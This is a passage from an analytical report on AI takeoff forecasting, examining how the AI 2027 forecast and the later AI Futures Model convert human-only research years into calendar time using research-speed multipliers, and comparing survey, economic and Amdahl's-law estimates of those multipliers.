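The last two columns differ because a faster rate of software progress makes each total year larger. At Ho's best guess, effective compute grew 45-fold a year instead of tenfold, so three total years multiply it by about 91,000. A forecaster who combines a high estimate of software progress from one source with a tenfold year from another is mixing two units.

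All these software years come from a period when research staffs were growing. If the staff had doubled every year throughout Forethought's six software years, a staff that stayed at its starting size would need about 22 years to do the same work, even with the allowance for duplication. If the staff had tripled every year, the constant staff would need about 55 years. Because the definition of human-only time holds the number of researchers fixed, the human-only time for an advance can be several times its number of software years.

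### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The conversion also assumes that software would have improved just as much without the growth in compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this. They removed improvements from a small modern *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements individually cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

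The switch to the transformer was different because its value grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to a 352-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. They attribute another 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale, to a change in how developers divided compute between larger models and more training text. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain they estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale.

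On this account, developers kept getting more out of the transformer, invented in 2017, because they kept running it on more chips, and an estimate based on dates counts this as steady progress in algorithms. The estimate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing transformers that all use *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the model at a time. Their efficiency rises about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, which amounts to no progress.

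Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolates from small training runs to runs roughly 100,000 times as large. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), whereas GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs could narrow the gap.

Efficiency gains at a fixed level of performance suggest that progress does not require growing compute. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year, even though the developers who achieved this were using less and less compute for each run. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with the same training compute. It also notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in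 training compute, and considers better data the likelier explanation.

Image recognition gives a less favourable result. Forethought compares two estimates of progress in efficiency. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI let performance vary and found a doubling every nine months. Researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale as their machines grew, and they would lose that opportunity if the hardware stopped growing.

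Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show how much depends on the way algorithms and compute combine. In the usual formula, capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If A and T both start at 100, C is 10,000 under either formula. If A then rises tenfold while T stays the same, C rises to 100,000 under the usual formula but stays at 10,000 under the alternative.

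They also say the past might mislead because developers expected more chips every year. Developers therefore had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale, but little reason to look for ones that make the best of a fixed supply. Automated researchers with fixed hardware would have different incentives and might find different algorithms. The record cannot show how many such algorithms exist, because nobody at the leading companies has had to depend on them.

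Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. The model implies that if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, the model predicts that AI systems would reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts.

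Whitfill and colleagues checked the model by testing whether the time horizon rises with compute at the same steady rate within the Llama and Qwen families. A common slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation, and about 95 per cent after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. The fit supports the link between compute and capability, but it does not show whether chips or people produced the better algorithms. They do not regard the evidence as decisive.

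The historical trend is not enough to determine whether researchers or chips drove progress, because both grew together. When Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to their model, they get the same equation as before if labour and compute grow at similar rates. A forecaster who attributes progress to researchers can therefore fit the past as well as one who attributes it to chips, but they would make opposite predictions about a company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers and no new chips.

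### Narrow and broad progress

In the past, a year of progress improved AI at many things at once, but a year's worth of AI-led progress might improve it at fewer. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which make them useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research requires only narrow capabilities, so AI systems could become much better at that research while improving slowly at most other work.

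Such a split could arise because some results are much easier to check than others. A computer can test whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. It is harder to check whether a business plan or legal advice was good, and finding out may take years. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration would extend to much of mathematics and programming but leave AI's abilities very uneven across fields.

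The same problem can arise within AI research. If AI systems could improve only some of the steps in training a model, the other steps would limit the total gain, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the steps that AI cannot improve account for most of the cost.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably would not stop it from accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues likewise allow that narrow progress could spread, for instance if AI researchers discovered how to train systems that learn from far fewer examples.

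Some measures of a year's progress handle this problem better than others. If all the new algorithms helped only with tasks that are easy to check, effective compute could rise a thousandfold while broad capabilities barely changed. The time horizon that Whitfill and colleagues use could also rise quickly in that case, because it covers software tasks. An index built from many benchmarks covers a wider range of tasks, but Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. A forecast of "ten years of progress in one" could therefore be correct by the forecaster's chosen measure even if the resulting AI system were quite unlike the one that people would have built in ten years.

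## How long would humans alone take, and what does dividing by a speed-up give?

The fullest use of this division so far is the takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025 to accompany *AI 2027*. It names four AI systems, each more capable than the last, and estimates how long a fixed staff of human researchers would need to get from one to the next. The forecast assumes that the first system arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not increase after that. In its median estimate, more than a century of human research would take about a year with the AI speed-up.

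### Four milestones

The first system is a *superhuman coder*. For a system to qualify at a company with 1,000 researchers, the company must be able to run 30,000 copies of it on 5 per cent of its compute, and each copy must finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer. People still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for all of AI research, so its arrival amounts to full automation. It mainly adds *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

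Kokotajlo and Lifland define the *superintelligent AI researcher* as one that is twice as far above the best researcher at the company, on a logarithmic scale, as that person is above the median one. They surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that a company whose researchers all had the taste of its best one would progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of median researchers. Two such steps give 3.25², so the superintelligent researcher would be roughly ten times as good as the best human.

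To count as *artificial superintelligence*, a system must meet a similar standard in every cognitive task, from law to chemistry, measured against the best person in each profession instead of the best at one company.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median and 80% interval) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
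| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

An 80 per cent interval is a range the forecaster expects to contain the true value four times out of five. The multipliers of 5 and 25 come from estimates of how much each part of the research would speed up and from surveys of researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 250 by multiplying 25 by the tenfold gain in taste. Similar reasoning would have raised the last multiplier another eighteenfold, but they chose eightfold because they expected returns to research to fall.

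### Where the human-only years come from

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what the superhuman coder might still lack. They give a 15 per cent chance that it lacks almost nothing and is already a superhuman researcher, so the gap takes no time. They give a 25 per cent chance that it needs new *training environments* (practice tasks with a way to score the results) that use no more compute than the old ones. People would take about two years to design those. They give a 30 per cent chance that the new environments need much more compute, so researchers would first have to make training more efficient, which would take about five years. The other 30 per cent is for a scientific obstacle, such as finding a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would also take about five years. They approximate the last three cases with a single distribution whose median is four years.

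Kokotajlo and Lifland expect years, not decades, even in the scientific case, because researchers overcame similar barriers quickly in the past. Their example is game-playing AI, where they put the path from AlphaGo to the more data-efficient EfficientZero at about a decade. They also argue that most obstacles serious enough to rule out a superhuman researcher in 2027 would have ruled out the superhuman coder too. This argument depends on the assumed date, so the four-year estimate would not automatically apply if the superhuman coder arrived in 2035.

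Research staffs also grew over the past decade. Kokotajlo and Lifland keep the staff fixed by definition, and say they account for diminishing returns in this first gap intuitively, without an explicit adjustment. If their intuition actually reflected four years of progress at the historical pace, with the number of researchers doubling every year, a constant staff would need about eight years, even with Forethought's allowance for duplicated work.

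For the second gap they use a rule. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of the AI systems' labour by the same amount, so equal ratios of ability cost equal numbers of doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland look back to the point when AI matches the company's median researcher, which they expect slightly before the superhuman coder. By then, they estimate, the field will have accumulated about ten years of research, counting each year at its 2025 size. They think humans would need another five years to get from there to the superhuman researcher, which would raise the total from 10 to 15, or by half. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so the total has to rise by half twice more:

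**15 × (15/10)² − 15 ≈ 19 years**

If the first step took ten years instead of five, the total would double from 10 to 20 and then have to double twice more:

**20 × (20/10)² − 20 = 60 years**

Doubling the guess for the first step therefore triples the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval for that step is 1 to 25 years, for which the rule gives 2.3 to 394 years. Their published interval for the result is almost the same, at 2.3 to 380 years, so nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty about the first step. For simplicity, they fix the amount of past research at ten years. With five years, the rule would give 30 years instead of 19, and with twenty, it would give 14.

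The rule also adds together years that represent different amounts of research. Past research is measured in 2025 years, but the human-only years measure work by the larger staff that the company has when the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. If that staff did twice as much research in a year, the five human-only years would count as ten on the 2025 scale. The rule would then give 60 years on the 2025 scale, or 30 years of work for the larger staff.

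Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the last gap in steps the size of the previous one. They estimate that surpassing a whole profession, rather than one company's staff, takes a bit less than one step, and that extending the ability to every other field takes about half a step. They round the total up to 1.5, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.5. At the median values, about 34 years of research have accumulated by the end of the second gap, and this total has to grow 3.4-fold, which takes another 80 years. Their simulation, which draws from the whole range of each input, gives the published median of 95 years.

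### Doing the division

If H is the human-only time for a gap and the multiplier rises exponentially from M₁ to M₂ across it, the integral from the general form of the calculation becomes:

**time = (H / M₁) × (1 − M₁/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)**

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation instead of using this formula, so putting their median inputs into the formula gives a rough check on their results.

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Years by the formula (arithmetic, not from the forecast) | Median years in the simulation |
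|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first result is a little too high because the formula leaves out the 15 per cent chance that the gap takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to 0.34 years, which rounds to the published figure.

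The three results add up to about ten months, but the forecast's median dates are thirteen months apart, because the medians of lopsided distributions generally do not add up to the median of the total. Each gap has a small chance of taking very long, and a delay in any one of them delays the end date.

The first gap, which would take humans alone four years, takes up almost half of the ten months because the multiplier is lowest then. Doubling the four years would add nearly five months to the total, while doubling the 95 years would add only two. The 95 years is the most speculative of the three human-only times, but it has the least effect on the median if the multiplier rises as assumed. If the multiplier stayed at 25 once AI had fully automated research, the last two gaps would take about four and a half years instead of five and a half months.

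Kokotajlo and Lifland did not have time to model uncertainty about the multipliers, so the published intervals reflect only the uncertainty in human-only time. Halving all four multipliers would double the ten months to about twenty. The forecast's upper end of 56 years for the second gap also looks like a slip, because 380 human-only years would take about six years by the formula, and the range of dates for that milestone ends in 2034.

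### A second opinion

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to estimate the first two gaps. (Three of them answered for the second.)

| Gap | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher, calendar time | 0.3 years | 0.55 years |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher, human-only time | 19 years | 11.5 years |
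| Researcher to superintelligent researcher, calendar time | 0.3 years | 1 year |

For the second gap, the FutureSearch forecasters gave a shorter human-only time than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but an AI-driven time about three times as long. With multipliers rising from 25 to 250, their 11.5 human-only years of work would take about two months. For it to take a year, the average multiplier would have to be about 11. They must have expected a much smaller speed-up, or delays that the division leaves out. Their upper estimate for the gap was 27 human-only years, far below the 380 in the main forecast.

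Three or four people are too few to settle which figures are right. But their answers show that reasonable forecasters can roughly agree on the human-only time and still disagree about the calendar time, so better estimates of the human record would not resolve the whole dispute.

### Advances that humans might never make

The last interval runs from 2.4 to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but that software might improve extremely slowly near the end if nobody could train with more compute. The rule for doublings of effort can easily produce very long times. If the last gap contained 7.5 steps instead of 1.5, it would take about 14,700 human-only years, even with every other input at its median.

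Nobody can estimate what a research staff would achieve in a million years, so the upper end is better understood as a chance that the final milestone is out of reach on fixed hardware. The forecast dates reflect that chance, with a median of April 2028 for superintelligence but an 80 per cent interval that extends beyond 2100. The headline figure of about one year is therefore the middle of a very wide distribution, in which there is at least a 10 per cent chance that software alone would not reach superintelligence this century.

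A more basic problem is that an advance people could never make has an infinite human-only time. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that some abilities are out of reach however much effort people put in. Magnus Carlsen, they say, could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. They use the example to argue that measurements of efficiency understate the value of new capabilities, but it is also relevant to human-only time.

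Human-only time measures how long people would take to build a system, not to match its performance. People wrote chess programs that beat the world champion, for example, though no person can play as well as the best programs. The human-only time for a superhuman system would therefore be infinite only if building it required an idea that no human researcher could ever find, however many experiments the field ran. Nobody knows whether artificial superintelligence requires such an idea.

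In principle, the calendar time can still be finite. Suppose AI systems would take a month to find an idea that would take humans 100 years. The multiplier for that step is 1,200. If the idea would take humans 10,000 years but AI systems still needed only a month, the multiplier would be 120,000, and dividing by it would still give a month because the human-only time cancels out.

In practice, forecasters estimate the human-only time and the multiplier separately, so the errors do not cancel. Someone who raises the human-only time from 100 to 10,000 years because the problem seems beyond people, but keeps the multiplier at 1,200, will predict more than eight years instead of one month. For such advances it would make more sense to estimate the AI systems' time directly, but there is no record of AI systems making comparable discoveries, which is why forecasters turned to the human record.

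Kokotajlo and Lifland meet the same difficulty when they justify multipliers as high as a million for the period after superintelligence. They suggest treating such a figure as a kind of average over fields where AI is a thousand times as fast as humans, fields where it is much faster, and fields where humans would never succeed. The speed-up in the last group is infinite, which would make a true average infinite too, so the million can only loosely describe the mixture.

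### What the authors concede and what they defend

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the numbers based on his own ideas, and Lifland extended them to the later milestones by what he calls rough extrapolation. They had no time to estimate each input independently, so their agreement on any particular number is weak evidence for it.

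Lifland argues that the human-only time can be divided by the multiplier because both refer to work on the same AI system, with the same easy discoveries already made. If people would need three years to make the next advance from that point, and AI systems would work five times as fast from the same point, then dividing three by five gives the number of years the AI systems would need.

Lifland's example of the mistake to avoid is from the group's own earlier work. A separate *AI 2027* model, used to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, assumed that a twofold speed-up in research would double the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as the speed-up lasted. But later years of research yield less than earlier ones. Lifland imagines an AI system that does research a million times as fast as people do but arrives when algorithms are almost as good as they can be. The system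 would make hardly any progress then, even though it would speed up today's research enormously. The takeoff forecast avoids this error as long as the human-only times account for the growing difficulty.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that forecasts should describe specific capabilities as well as fit economic models to past data. Their milestones, such as an AI system that does the work of the best researcher, are easier to picture than a tenfold increase in effective compute. But describing a milestone clearly does not make it easier to estimate how long reaching it would take. The four-year and nineteen-year figures are not based on any measurement that a critic could repeat.

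### The model that replaced the division

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the method with the AI Futures Model, which doesn't require anyone to guess the human-only time between milestones. It simulates AI research from the 2010s onwards, with settings chosen to roughly reproduce past progress, and continues the simulation into the future.

It begins the takeoff from a weaker milestone, the *automated coder*, which can replace a company's whole coding staff but does not have to be thirty times as fast or as numerous. The simulation then repeats four steps:

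1. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Each is only a partial substitute for the other, so extra coders eventually run short of chips.
2. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives *research effort*. Twice as much taste makes each experiment worth twice as much.
3. Research effort accumulates and makes software more efficient, but each further gain needs more accumulated effort than the last.
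4. More efficient software produces AI systems with better taste, which raises research effort in the next round.

Whether taste alone can make progress accelerate depends on two numbers, which Lifland calls β and m. A tenfold gain in software efficiency requires 10^β times as much accumulated research and makes taste 10^m times as good. Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, because taste then improves faster than the work gets harder. AI Futures Project calls this a *taste-only singularity*.

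With Lifland's median settings, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. The tenfold gain takes about 2.1 times as much accumulated research but makes taste only about 1.8 times as good, so progress from taste alone gradually slows down. Each doubling of the progress multiplier takes about 20 per cent longer than the previous one, whereas in the *AI 2027* forecast each took about 30 per cent less time. Ten doublings therefore take about 26 times as long as the first one with Lifland's settings, compared with about 3.2 times as long in the *AI 2027* forecast.

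The change came mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly research taste improves as AI systems become more capable. There is little direct evidence on research taste, so AI Futures Project looked at how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability in other fields. It combined this with surveys on how much better the best researchers are than median ones. The estimate of β comes from the simulated history.

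This model still uses the human record, but to measure how much research past gains required. This is an improvement because researchers can at least check the inputs against data on staff, chips and performance. However, AI Futures Project says that only some of the settings rest on data and that the rest are intuitive. It has replaced a guess about how long humans would need with a guess about how fast AI systems acquire good judgement. Researchers may be able to test the new guess sooner, and Lifland suggests measuring how well AI systems predict the results of experiments.

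### What the new model gives

The new model's median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is longer than the one-year median of the *AI 2027* forecast, but it still gives a 38 per cent chance of a year or less. The new model also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, because it lets the supply of compute grow. If better software does not get the company to superintelligence quickly, more chips may do so later. The old forecast held compute fixed and tended to produce either very fast or very slow takeoffs.

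In 17 per cent of all simulations, doublings shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*. The share rises to 35 per cent among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, as the old forecast assumed. Settings that bring the milestone early also tend to produce a faster takeoff.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that the longer span, from the automated coder to superintelligence, takes no more than a year, and a 43 per cent chance that it takes no more than three. In a comment on another copy of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a reader who had discussed the model with two of the team wrote that the median simulation takes five years. The reader also wrote that Lifland's own median is two years and Kokotajlo's is one and a half.

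The authors' own forecasts are thus for a considerably faster takeoff than their model's. Lifland raises the chance of a takeoff within a year to 30 per cent and within three years to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thinks that a company with abundant AI labour would move towards research that needs fewer chips. Both reasons are plausible, but the adjustment from a median of five years to two is again a matter of judgement. His distribution also has a long tail, with an 80th percentile that he put at ten years or a little more in the AXRP interview.

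Kokotajlo calls the model the best available account of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts it less to predict takeoff than to predict when automation will arrive. For now, he expects disputes about how to build such a model to matter more than better estimates of its parameters.

The results also depend on assumptions that seem to have little to do with takeoff. METR found that one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The reader who commented on the announcement changed the same setting slightly, and the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. Lifland ran some tests and concluded that takeoff was slower mainly because it started later. In the model, compute is growing more slowly by the 2030s, so a takeoff that begins then gets less help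 from new chips.

### Revisions in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the takeoff part of the model. In earlier versions, each software improvement took effect as soon as researchers found it. The new version simulates the training run a company needs before its leading model can benefit from an improvement. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

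Another change in August had the opposite effect. Lifland raised his settings after an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research persuaded him that AI systems were acquiring research taste faster than he had assumed. The model forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. If a government limited training or a company paused it, the real takeoff would be slower, but that would not prove the model wrong.

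The update also corrects the model's assumption that current progress was as fast as humans alone would have made it. The authors now think AI contributes too much for that to be a safe approximation. The old assumption understated the growth in effective compute behind recent improvements in the time horizon, so it made the automated coder seem closer than it was.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the other two as a forecaster for this update, adjusts his forecast for delays that the model may still leave out. In a quarter of the simulations, he sets a minimum of six months between the automated coder and an AI system that matches the best human experts at nearly everything. He also caps the length of some simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because the model does not include the possibility that AI will speed up chip production.

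## How much faster would AI research go if AI systems did it?

The *AI 2027* forecast relies on a multiplier for the speed of AI research that rises from 5 to 2,000. No company has had a fully automated research staff, so nobody has measured one. Forecasters have instead asked researchers to guess, multiplied separate gains together, and used formulas from economics.

Most estimates start from a company roughly like the one Forethought imagines, where thirty AI systems replace each researcher and each system works thirty times as fast as the researcher did. The company would have 30 × 30 = 900 times as much research labour as before, but Forethought's median estimate is that its software would improve only eight times as fast.

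### Why 900 times the labour brings less than 900 times the progress

The company's supply of chips does not grow with its staff. With thirty times as many researchers, each gets a thirtieth as much compute for experiments. Because each also works thirty times as fast, it has only 1/900 as much compute for the amount of work a person does in an hour. An AI system might write the code for an experiment in two minutes instead of an hour, but it would then wait as long as a person would for the result.

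Making researchers faster largely avoids the duplicated work that comes with adding more of them. It also helps when each idea builds on the last, because one researcher working thirty times as fast can do a month's reasoning in a day, while thirty researchers at normal speed may still need the whole month.

### Asking researchers directly

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies to imagine thirty copies of everyone at their company, all working thirty times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. Forethought reports that they expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. (Kokotajlo and Lifland put the lowest answer at about 1.5.)

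These answers include progress from new chips, which the extra researchers would not speed up. Forethought splits progress equally between compute and software, so it doubles the 5 to get a software multiplier of 10. The exact multiplier with that split is 9, because the compute half would continue at its old pace: ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust the result again because their superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best person at the company. They asked eight friends how many times faster a company would progress if everyone matched its best employee instead of its median one, and the median answer was 6.25. A real company already has some excellent people, so they count half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is √6.25 = 2.5. The adjusted multiplier is 24.

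The same five employees also estimated the gains from particular improvements, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs or testing ideas on smaller models. Multiplying those estimates together gave a geometric mean of 14 for overall progress, almost three times the direct answer. The gains probably overlap. For instance, if an AI system catches a bug before an experiment starts, there is no failed experiment to stop early.

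### Asking about a shortage of compute

Researchers may find it easier to imagine losing most of their compute than gaining 900 times as much labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers on Slack how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The answers ranged from 20 to 100 per cent of normal speed, with a median of 60 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that research at frontier companies depends more on compute, so they lowered the figure to 40 per cent.

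Kokotajlo and Lifland then imagined that everyone at the company worked thirty times as fast with the same chips, so each person would have a thirtieth of the usual compute per hour of work. They estimated that progress per hour of work would fall to 22 per cent of normal, which gives a progress multiplier of about 7 (30 × 0.22).

The 22 per cent looks like an arithmetic slip. If every tenfold cut in compute leaves 40 per cent of the speed, a thirtyfold cut amounts to 1.48 tenfold cuts and leaves 0.4^1.48, or 26 per cent. The multiplier would then be nearly 8. The decision to lower 60 per cent to 40 makes a much bigger difference:

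| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed with a thirtieth | Multiplier if everyone works 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (lowest answer) | 9% | 2.8 |
| 40% (the forecast's guess) | 26% | 7.7 |
| 60% (median answer) | 47% | 14 |
| 100% (highest answer, for theoretical work) | 100% | 30 |

The table is based on the assumption that each further cut in compute slows research by the same proportion. The polls suggest that the slowdown may grow with each cut. The Slack group's median estimate was that ten times as much compute would speed up research by a factor of only 1.18, and the median in a Twitter poll of 185 people was between 1.2 and 2. The Slack group therefore expected to lose much more from a tenfold cut than it would gain from a tenfold increase. If compute matters more as it becomes scarcer, the multipliers in the table are too high.

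A forecast that research would keep 40 per cent of its speed after a tenfold cut in compute implies an elasticity of about 0.4 between compute and research speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how a company might pace AI development, assumes an elasticity of 0.5 without measuring it. At that value, quadrupling research compute doubles research speed.

From the figure of 7, Kokotajlo and Lifland build up to the superhuman AI researcher in three steps:

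- They multiply by 3, with a range from 1.5 to 6, because the company also has thirty times as many workers. The extra workers could watch every experiment as it runs, stop it once it has little more to teach, and pursue theoretical work that needs few chips.
- They multiply by 2.5 because every worker is as good as the best employee.
- They multiply by somewhere between a quarter and 0.95 because copies of one AI system share the same blind spots. They call this a wild guess.

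The result is 26, with a 90 per cent interval from 8 to 139. This calculation did not account for AI systems also working through the night. Lifland would therefore raise the 7 to about 10, but Kokotajlo would not change it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that this method and the direct survey agreed so closely, at 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the same 2.5 for skill and only the first includes a discount for shared blind spots. That discount roughly halves the first estimate, so applying it to the second would reduce 24 to about 12.

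### Multiplying separate gains

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated the multipliers from the bottom up. They supposed that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about 100 times as fast, then asked how a company with a fixed supply of chips could use that speed.

The largest gain comes from concentrating compute on one project at a time. Suppose a team has 20 per cent of the company's chips. Giving the team all the chips today might make its project only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the code for the next experiment. If AI systems could write that code in almost no time, the project could go about five times as fast, so the company could finish its most urgent work first.

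| Source of gain | Superhuman coder | Further gain with the superhuman researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Giving urgent projects more chips | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping experiments early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| More thought about which experiments to run | – | 2 to 8 |
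| Better judgement about which experiments to run | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| **Combined multiplier** | **5.8** | **417 (including 5 from the coder)** |

Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded the first result down to 5 but rejected the second, 417, because it felt too high, and used 25 instead. Both results come from the same method, so rejecting the second is also a reason to doubt the first, as they acknowledge. Small errors compound quickly when a forecaster multiplies guesses. If each of the seven further gains were 50% too high, their product would be about 17 times too high, which is roughly the ratio of 417 to 25.

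### A formula from economics

Forethought gets another estimate from the formula in its own model. With software at a given level:

**speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5**

The exponent of 0.5 on labour reflects an assumption that half of software progress is attributable to thinking and half to experiments.

Working thirty times as fast multiplies labour by 30, which makes progress 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. Having thirty times as many workers helps less, because Forethought discounts for duplicated work by raising the number of workers to the power of 0.6. This lowers the exponent to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so progress becomes 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

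The result depends on both how much labour the company has and how it gets it. If the entire 900-fold increase came from extra workers at human speed, the multiplier would be 900^0.3, or about 8. If the increase came entirely from speed, the multiplier would be 30.

The multiplier of 15 also depends on the equal split between labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's research spending. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match the elasticity of output to that input, so they give compute an exponent of about two-thirds. That leaves one-third for labour, which reduces the multiplier to 6.

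The table below compares the estimates so far. The first four rows describe AI systems that match each employee, and the last three describe systems that match the best employee.

| Method | People asked | Software multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 5 | 10 |
| Separate gains, same survey | 5 | 28 |
| Effect of less compute | 6, plus a Twitter poll | 21 |
| Economic formula | none | 15 |
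| Direct question, adjusted for skill | 5, plus 8 about skill | 24 |
| Effect of less compute, adjusted for skill and blind spots | 6, plus 8 about skill | 26 |
| Separate gains, forecasters' own guesses | none | 417 (rejected) |

The estimate of 21 multiplies a factor of 7 for speed by a factor of 3 for numbers. Forethought describes the researchers as expecting to be 40 per cent slower with a tenth of the compute. The Slack group did say this, but the factor of 7 comes from the forecasters' more pessimistic assumption of 60 per cent. Using the group's median would give about 42.

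Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who built Forethought's model, chose a range of 2 to 32 for the multiplier, with a median of 8, which is lower than most of these figures. They deliberately set it low, partly to allow for the easy improvements that earlier AI systems would already have found. Their distribution gives every doubling the same probability, so the multiplier has a 25 per cent chance of being below 4 and a 25 per cent chance of being above 16.

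### Amdahl's law

Faster research labour may leave some parts of the process untouched. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, shows how much this limits the whole. If a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose coding takes half of a 100-day project and AI makes the coding 100 times as fast. The coding then takes half a day instead of 50 days, but the rest of the work still takes 50 days, so the project takes 50.5 days and the speed-up is just under 2. Even if the coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.

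Critics of large multipliers argue that some part of AI research, such as collecting data from people, will be hard to automate. If AI cannot speed up a part that takes a tenth of the time now, as in Thorstad's example, the multiplier cannot exceed 10. A multiplier of 250 would require that everything AI cannot speed up takes less than 0.4 per cent of the time today, and a multiplier of 2,000 would require less than 0.05 per cent.

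Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes a fixed list of tasks, while researchers can choose to do different ones. They imagine an AI system that is very good at choosing experiments but can't help run them. If a team spends five days choosing an experiment and five days running it, an AI system that chose instantly would let the team run twice as many experiments in the same time. If each experiment were also three times as informative, progress would be six times as fast, even though each experiment still took five days to run.

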